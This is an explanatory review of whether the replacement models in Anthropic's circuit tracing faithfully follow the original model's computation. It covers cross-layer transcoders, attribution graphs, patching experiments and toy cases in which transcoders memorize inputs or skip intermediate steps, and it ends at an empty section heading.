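# Mechanistic faithfulness of the replacement model in Anthropic's circuit tracing

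## The replacement model and what it means for it to be faithful

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. Anthropic published it in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, largely on a small 18-layer research model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Researchers build a second model, called the replacement model, whose parts are easier to read. They trace the steps by which it reaches the output and treat those steps as a hypothesis about the original model. The hypothesis can be wrong even when both models give the same answer. The replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs by the same steps as the original.

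The method is no longer central to the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted from fully decomposing models into interpretable parts towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

### From neurons to features

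A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use neurons to process each position separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a substitute that has far more units than the MLP layer has neurons, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of the units at zero on any given token. These units are called features, and many match a concept people can name. Researchers usually measure this sparsity by L0, the average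 number of features active per token.

A transcoder is a substitute of this kind that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) covers one layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

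$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ gives each feature a single number, its preactivation. JumpReLU passes that number on if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The decoder then estimates the real MLP output $y^{\ell}$ from the features of this layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

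A feature that reads at layer 3 thus has one output vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the top. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second approximates a count of active features, because the tanh function levels off at 1 and a very strong activation is therefore penalized little more than a moderate one. The penalty includes the length of the feature's decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $c$ sets its steepness.

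Neither loss depends on how the MLP layer computes its output from its input. Faithfulness is in question because any set of features that predicts the outputs well with few active units scores well, whether or not the underlying model uses a similar computation.

### The replacement model, and the local one

Researchers build the replacement model by replacing every MLP output in the underlying model with the CLT's estimate. Attention runs as usual. They trained the CLT only on residual streams from the underlying model, but in the replacement model, later features read a stream that already contains errors from earlier features. These errors compound, and the two models diverge.

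To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the underlying model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators (the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream) and its MLP outputs. They then hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values and add a constant at every layer and token position, $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, equal to the CLT's error there.

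The resulting model matches the underlying model's activations and outputs perfectly on that prompt. The first layer receives the same tokens, and the CLT's estimate plus its error equals the true MLP output, so the next layer receives the true residual stream, and so on up to the final prediction. A transcoder with random weights would match just as perfectly, because the error terms would make up the difference. The exact match is therefore no evidence about mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it as one moves away. The match does let researchers split the underlying model's activations on the prompt into contributions that sum to them.

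### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Those contributions make up the attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues introduce it with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which represent the constants just described. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

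With attention and normalization held fixed, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight sums all the linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. A target's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges. Take a "Texas" feature on the Dallas prompt, with numbers invented for illustration:

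| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge into "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" feature | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| a competing feature | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| error nodes | – | – | 0.9 |
| Preactivation | | | 3.0 |

If the "Texas" feature's threshold is 1.0, its activation is 3.0 and it influences the features it feeds. Halving the "Dallas" feature lowers this activation to 2.0. If "Texas" feeds a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, the edge between them falls from 1.5 to 1.0.

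The real graph is far larger, so researchers prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold and reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". This looks like reasoning in two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. "Dallas" features also have direct positive edges to "Austin" features, a shortcut that skips Texas. Lindsey and colleagues state that all of this describes the replacement model, and they then inhibited the supernodes in Haiku itself to see whether the real model behaved accordingly.

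### What faithfulness means

In the invented example, halving "Dallas" lowers the input to "say Austin" by 0.5 in the local replacement model. The underlying model has MLP neurons rather than a "Texas" unit to carry the change forward. When the Dallas signal weakens, their response may lower "say Austin" by the same amount, by much more, or hardly at all. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as the extent to which the two models respond alike to perturbations. Strictly, faithfulness is whether the two models take the same steps, and comparing their responses is a way of measuring it. Models with different steps can still respond alike to every perturbation researchers try.

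Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original model's, and would then go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and making the CLT match every layer's output instead of only the final output. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the same team, Olah (2025) agrees that matching at every step leaves less room for a different mechanism, much as a sorting program forced to match another's memory after each step would probably have to be the same program. However, Olah also constructs toy cases in which transcoders learn a different mechanism anyway.

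Olah also explains why this concern arose late. Sparse autoencoders, an earlier kind of sparse dictionary, re-describe a layer's own activations. A clumsy description of what a vector contains may be hard to use, but it does not mislead. A transcoder models the computation from one vector to another, so its description can be readable and accurate on ordinary data but still false about how the original model computes the result.

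### Matching outputs

Researchers can measure several things more easily than faithfulness, but none of them is a substitute for it. The simplest is whether the replacement model, without error terms, predicts the same next token as the underlying model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, did so on 50% of test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives this as about half of prompts from the Pile, a public text collection. But Ameisen and colleagues had filtered the prompts to keep only tokens that the underlying model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. On unfiltered text, the easy tokens would raise agreement, and the tokens the underlying model gets wrong might lower it.

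The same CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Haiku is the model in the Dallas example and the other case studies of the companion paper, so the better-known results come from the CLT with the larger error. Open CLTs have errors in a similar range. The CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left 27.07% of the variance unexplained on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba.

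*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. In tests using open per-layer transcoders for four Qwen-3 models, the replacement model's top token matched the original's in 97.3% to 98.7% of cases. These figures are not directly comparable with the 50%, so they don't show that the substitutes have nearly caught up. Mao and colleagues tested 50 prompts for each of three memory operations, all in fixed templates that end partway through a structured record. In one template, the model chooses among only four commands. The researchers did not filter out easy tokens or state whether the error terms were in place during the test. If they were, near-perfect agreement follows by construction.

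One replacement can also match a model's outputs better than another while matching its layers worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built a substitute for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and training a linear map to correct the result. Its output probabilities were closer to the original model's than those of a replacement model made from transcoders, but its reconstruction of the MLP outputs was clearly worse. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a replacement model matches the original's outputs, and even weaker evidence that it follows the same steps. A wrong output does not refute a particular path in a graph either, since a single error anywhere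 in the computation can make the prediction wrong.

### Completeness

Completeness concerns how much of a graph runs through error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues measure with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On one of their sample prompts, the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The scores can be higher with smaller open models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report about 0.95 and 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

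Incompleteness can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with the letters scrambled and the capitals mixed up, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal features got their input. That graph is incomplete rather than unfaithful, and its error nodes show readers where the explanation is missing. Unfaithful edges look the same as faithful ones, so a graph with no error nodes could still show a complete mechanism that the underlying model does not have.

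### The older "circuit faithfulness"

Before transcoders, researchers often used "circuit" to mean a subset of the model's own components, such as attention heads and MLP layers. They called a circuit faithful if it was sufficient for the task, meaning that the model still performed the task after they ablated (removed or overwrote) the contributions of everything outside the circuit. Those components are known to be part of the model, but a replacement model's features may not correspond to anything in the original. A set of features could therefore be sufficient to produce the answer in the replacement model without showing what the real MLP layers do. Ameisen and colleagues also cite work by Miller and colleagues that found the older measure highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

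Ablating the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary, which is too strict a standard for faithfulness. If the path through Texas and the shortcut from Dallas both make "Austin" more likely, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model was using both.

### Faithfulness, simplicity and the one-quarter figure

Olah sorts criticisms of transcoders into two broad groups: faithfulness, which is whether the transcoder captures the true mechanism, and simplicity, which is whether it does so in the cleanest way. A transcoder might fail at simplicity by approximating one continuous quantity with a great many features, which could each be accurate but tedious to read together. Olah thinks a failure of simplicity makes the mechanism harder to understand, while a failure of faithfulness undermines the reason for doing this research. Many criticisms involve both, such as feature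 splitting, where one concept breaks up into several narrow features.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They add that this is hard to quantify precisely, that the published examples are successes, and that even in those examples the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure measures how often the researchers were satisfied, not how often the graph was true of the model. A satisfying graph may be unfaithful, and an unsatisfying one may contain no false edge but omit the interesting part. The latter happened when Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but how the model identified 1945 as correct depended on where its attention heads looked,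 which the method takes as given.

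## Testing the graphs by perturbing the real model

An attribution graph implies that changing one feature will change particular other features and the answer. Researchers can make that change in the underlying model and see whether the predicted effects follow. In the published case studies they usually did, but some of those effects were guaranteed to appear. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the researchers made the change.

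### Constrained patching

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so researchers have to alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers to change it in the underlying model.

Ameisen and colleagues call their technique constrained patching. They first run the underlying model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activations of the features. They then choose a feature $s$, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activation $a_s$, and a range of layers, the last of which is the intervention layer. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, they replace the recorded MLP output $y^{\ell}$ with

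$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

where $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector that the feature writes to that layer. A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, and −1 reverses it. Finally, they run the model with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values and the attention patterns fixed at their recorded ones. Above the intervention layer, the model's own MLP layers respond to whatever reaches them.

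Adding the vectors while the model runs would risk counting the effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the underlying model, the layer 2 output may help cause the layer 3 output. If so, a change at layer 2 already changes layer 3, and adding the layer 3 vector as well would count that change twice. Fixing the outputs in advance avoids this, but it also prevents the MLP layers inside the range from reacting to the change. If the range ran to the top of the model, no MLP computation would be left to test.

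Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range after the change. This captures how those features react, but only as the CLT models them, and errors can cascade through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges.

### Direct effects and knock-on effects

Ameisen and colleagues use an example to explain what their experiments test. Feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the probability of token X. Inhibiting A automatically lowers B, so only the later effects on C and X are informative.

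On the Dallas prompt, A could be "Dallas", B "Texas", C "say Austin" and X the token "Austin". In the invented numbers used earlier, "Dallas" contributed 2.0 to a preactivation of 3.0 for "Texas". Multiplying the "Dallas" feature by −1 changes its contribution to −2.0, which lowers the preactivation to −1.0 and switches "Texas" off. If the intervention layer is the one at which "Texas" reads the residual stream, this result follows from arithmetic alone, because with attention fixed, only linear steps lie between the two features in both the real model and the replacement. The researchers would therefore see "Texas" switch off even if the real model never used that feature.

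The effect on "say Austin" might not appear, because it depends on how the real model's MLP neurons respond to the weaker Dallas signal.

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways that effects beyond the intervention layer can differ from the graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect may not exist in the underlying model, which they call unfaithfulness. They treat changes in the underlying model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are simple to interpret and free of these artefacts.

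### Interventions that went as predicted

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's completions were no longer capitals.

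They then took "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and added them to the original prompt while inhibiting "Texas". Haiku answered "Sacramento", California's capital. This is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer, but weaker evidence about the route by which it does so. In the original graph, "Texas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin", and either route could account for the result.

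The addition experiments separate the routes better. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph shows one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which acts like an entry in an addition table and promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "_6" features. This suppressed the last-digit pathway, left the size pathways mostly intact, and made Haiku answer 98 with confidence. The first digit still matches the correct answer, 95, but the last digit is 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Inhibiting the approximate-size features suppressed the size pathways and left the last-digit pathway alone.

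Lindsey and colleagues found the same "_6 + _9" feature active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the year of volume 36. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through the features for the sum. When they substituted a "_9 + _9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. These interventions tested an indirect effect in a context far from the arithmetic prompt.

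The 18-layer research model gave similar results. It completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt contains a path for each letter, and inhibiting the features for a word inhibited the features for saying its initial. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" also lowered the "say DA_" features. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, inhibiting the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features strongly affected the answer "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups act through parallel paths.

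Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether Haiku plans its rhymes. Features for candidate rhyme words were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line of a couplet. Changing these features altered the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a study by Hanna and Ameisen (2026) that sets two testable conditions for planning. The features must predict the rhyme word before the model writes it, and they must also causally affect whether the model writes it, since a feature could predict a word without helping to produce it.

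### Where the model departed from the graph

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "_9" instead of "_6" on the addition prompt, Haiku answered 91. By the reasoning that explains 98, the model should have added 6 to 6 and answered 92. They comment that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt". Both 98 and 91 fit the broader claim that one pathway handles the last digit and another the size, but only 98 fits the graph's more detailed account of which digits the model adds.

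Many predicted effects also appeared only at unnatural strengths. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so the researchers pushed it to a negative value. On the acronym prompt, inhibiting "say _A" had only a minor effect at −1 and a clear one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this group contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and that it affects the answer only through "say DA_". On the Dallas prompt, swaps needed larger injections when the injected place was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, they injected the synonym features at six times their normal activation, although the change appeared at about four times.

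Ameisen and colleagues think the features can still play the roles shown in the graph, and that the interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. That is plausible, because several features often share a role and constrained patching leaves out whatever a feature writes above the intervention layer. But a large enough intervention might also change the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and success at six times the normal activation cannot rule that out.

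One prediction failed outright. In Haiku, "unknown name" features help trigger "can't answer" features, which lead the model to decline questions about people it does not recognize. Activating the "unknown name" features on a question about Michael Jordan should therefore have made the model decline, but it did not. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

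In another case, the result depended on whether attention was free to change. Haiku began to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, then refused at the start of its second sentence, with "However". The graph showed "new sentence" features promoting that word. When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero with attention fixed, the model mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond, the model went on complying. The features seem to matter for the refusal, but through a mechanism absent from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found a starker case in the multiple-choice question about World War II, where fixing attention keeps the answer from changing. If a graph is wrong because the real effect runs through attention, a test with fixed attention cannot detect the mistake.

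### Three quantitative tests

The case studies check a few predictions that the researchers selected. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests.

The first compares a feature's influence on the output with the effect of removing it. To compute influence, they take the absolute value of every edge in the graph, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all the paths from the feature to the output. With $P$ for the matrix of scaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

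$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Anthropic's researchers ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Influence predicted the size of the effect best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. The longer paths in the graphs therefore contain information about which features matter, but the test does not show that features affect the output through the particular paths in the graph.

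In the second test, the researchers ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in the features downstream of it. The influence of one feature on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of the change. A feature that excited its target when the graph showed inhibition would therefore have counted as a success. The patching range ran from the ablated feature's layer to two layers above it. If the 0.72 includes targets within that range, some of the agreement follows by construction.

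The third test compares the local replacement model as a whole with the underlying model. The researchers made the same change to the residual stream in both, at a single token position and with attention fixed. They added a feature's encoder vector, added a random direction, or perturbed a feature further upstream, which they consider the most realistic of the three. They then compared the resulting changes in the two models' activations at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4.

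If that error is divided by the squared size of the real change, a prediction of no change would have an error of 1. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the real change would have an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever its length. Most of the error one layer later would then come from mispredicting the direction of the change, with little from errors in its size.

The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, while the errors in size grew so large that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. Dictionaries with more features were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders after several layers.

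This third test used the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues do not specify the model for the first two, and they give no equivalent figures for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to the methods paper for systematic evaluation, so individual interventions support the best-known graphs, but there is no overall measure of their faithfulness.

### Reconciling the tests with the case studies

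Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay over layers seems at odds with their successful interventions, many of which concern effects that reach the output. They suspect a combination of factors. One likely cause of the errors in size is that the local replacement model keeps its normalization denominators fixed. In the real model, a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also raises the denominator, which scales the change down. Without this scaling, effects in the local replacement model can grow too large while still pointing in roughly the right direction.

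The case studies are also a looser test, and Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". They usually perturbed a whole supernode and checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. They typically tried several intervention layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The graphs imply far more specific predictions about the effect of any feature at any layer on any other. Those predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream. A graph can therefore be right that "Texas" raises "Austin" but wrong about how much, or about the steps between them.

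Lindsey and colleagues limited their flexibility by choosing labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of perturbing them. But they could still choose the layer and strength of the perturbations, and each option gives a predicted effect another chance to appear. Many of the case studies also rely on a single prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that researchers should treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation and check how its results vary with resampled inputs and paraphrased prompts.

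### Controls and rival mechanisms

A control group helps to show whether any sufficiently strong intervention would have worked. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 swap interventions on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, using a public CLT and letting attention change. They automatically grouped features by their responses to related prompts. For each swap, they also tried random features, matched in number and distribution across layers. Across 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, the labelled features changed the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the random features. Features chosen only for their high influence in the graph did so in 4.2% of cases.

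The gap makes it very unlikely that the Dallas results come from brute force alone. The margin was smaller in other domains: 41.7% against 7.6% for company founders, and 18.9% against 1.1% for painters' first names. The 72.8% does not measure how often the model reasons in two steps. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, and they searched for a better strength when the default failed. Capital features can promote the capital's name without any step through the state.

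Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more general objection. They describe a CLT as faithful when its outputs match the original model's, and argue that this test cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same output. The readable parts of the transcoder might therefore correspond to nothing in the real model. This is a fair objection to output matching, but Anthropic's standard is whether the two models respond alike to perturbations. Šekrst and Geld concede that in the Dallas experiment the researchers measured the effect in the real model. A replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear, as happened with the "unknown name" features. Šekrst and Geld conclude that interventions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the features being changed still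 belong to the transcoder. The "Sacramento" answer shows that Haiku responds to the California vectors as if they represented California, but Haiku might not normally compute with those vectors as units.

Interventions can also mislead by changing the conditions under which the rest of the model works. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using older circuit faithfulness scores, which researchers compute by overwriting the signals outside a circuit. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the better-scoring circuit reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected ranking errors, which suggests that overwriting those signals was partly responsible.

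These percentages do not carry over to attribution graphs. Geng and colleagues did not test transcoders, and their own measure of a circuit's behaviour relied on replacing signals. Constrained patching also disturbs the model less, because it changes a few features and keeps the rest of the recorded MLP outputs. But setting a feature to −5 or to six times its normal activation, with attention fixed, puts the later layers in a state that may never occur in ordinary text. Their response shows what the model can do in that state, which may differ from what it did on the original prompt.

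## Tests against known mechanisms, and steps the transcoder skips

Nobody knows Haiku's true mechanism, so a failed perturbation test shows that a graph is wrong somewhere but rarely shows what the model does instead. When a network is small enough to write down, researchers know its mechanism and can compare the transcoder with it. They have found that a transcoder can reproduce such a network's outputs accurately while memorizing an input that the network processes like any other, or while skipping an intermediate step.

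### Memorizing a data point

Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It uses two neurons per number and the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the layer's own units, with one feature per neuron. Olah then repeated a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which responds to $p$ and outputs $p$:

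$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The features for the first three numbers also shifted, so that they no longer responded to $p$. The sparsity penalty explains this, because reconstructing $p$ with the layer's own units takes three active features, while the memorizing feature does it alone. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines whether such features form. The memorizing feature is inaccurate here because the layer has not memorized $p$, but a similar feature would be accurate in a layer that had, and language models probably do memorize some of their training data.

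Both mechanisms give the right output on $p$, so the reconstruction error there does not reveal the difference. The Jacobian does. For the first three numbers, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ chosen for illustration, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{transcoder} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

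The real layer computes each output from its own input alone, while the transcoder makes each output depend on all three inputs. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.8, the real layer outputs (0.8, 1, 1) and the memorizing feature outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8).

### Jacobian matching

Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the real layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is built from the input and output weights of whichever neurons are active. It therefore reflects the mechanism, but it stays the same if someone reorders the neurons, or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights. The extra loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices:

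$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{transcoder} \rVert_F^2$$

In the example it equals 6, one for each wrong entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive in practice, so Olah estimates the loss with random vectors $v$ and a scaling constant $K$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \; K\, \lVert J_{MLP}\, v - J_{transcoder}\, v \rVert_2^2$$

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, can estimate this with little compute. Adding the loss removed the memorizing feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

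Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy the Jacobian-matching loss by "gradient masking", using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features affect the Jacobian but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. The tanh penalty reduces this problem. He also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A good transcoder should leave out the small ones. Olah calls the note very preliminary and does not present Jacobian matching as the ideal solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLP layers in Gemma.

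### Skipping a step

Olah's transcoder replaces one layer, so it can misrepresent a step but can't merge two steps into one, as features that span several layers can. Anthropic's researchers noticed this risk before they published circuit tracing. In a 2024 article on their Transformer Circuits Thread about a related cross-layer method, they warned that its causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

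Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network in which a CLT does skip a step. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1) \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

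One of $e$ and $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ equals 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which checks that both are the case:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated on combinations in which one of the XORs is false.

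Take $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$. Then $e$ and $h$ equal 1, $f$ and $g$ equal 0, and $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$. Now delete $e$ after the first layer has computed it:

| | $e$ | $h$ | Network's output $i$ | CLT's prediction of $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e$ deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network's output falls to 0 because the second layer needs both intermediate values. The CLT still predicts 1 because its features read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ before the deletion. An attribution graph for this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer directly, and the intermediate values as by-products.

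Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept the two steps. Their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, although the original inputs were still available in the residual stream. Jacobian matching might detect the CLT's error if researchers extended it to several layers, because the real second layer's output changes with $e$ and the CLT's estimate of it does not.

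A CLT is meant to merge layers when several of them build up the same feature together, as if they were one large MLP. A single feature that writes to all of them then describes the computation well. To distinguish this from a sequence of steps, Lange and colleagues propose cutting the connection between the layers. If the behaviour breaks, as it does in the toy network, the later layer was using a result computed by the earlier one; otherwise, the layers were only reinforcing each other.

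### Why the shortcut is cheap

Lange and colleagues trace the error to the sparsity penalty, which uses the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joint length is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Penalizing the four vectors separately would give 4. The penalty on such a feature therefore grows only with the square root of the number of layers it writes to.

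The tanh function reduces the shortcut's penalty further. With an activation of 1 and a steepness constant of 1, the shared feature has a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, while four separate features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $4 \times \tanh(1) \approx 3.05$. Some CLTs instead control sparsity by keeping a fixed number of active features, so the additional decoder vectors add no penalty.

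A shallow shortcut usually needs more features in total than a multi-step computation. A network that checked whether ten XORs were all true would need 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, while a lookup table like the CLT's would need 1,024 features just for the true combinations. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist, so a large dictionary can hold a large lookup table with little penalty per input.

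### Signs of skipping in language models

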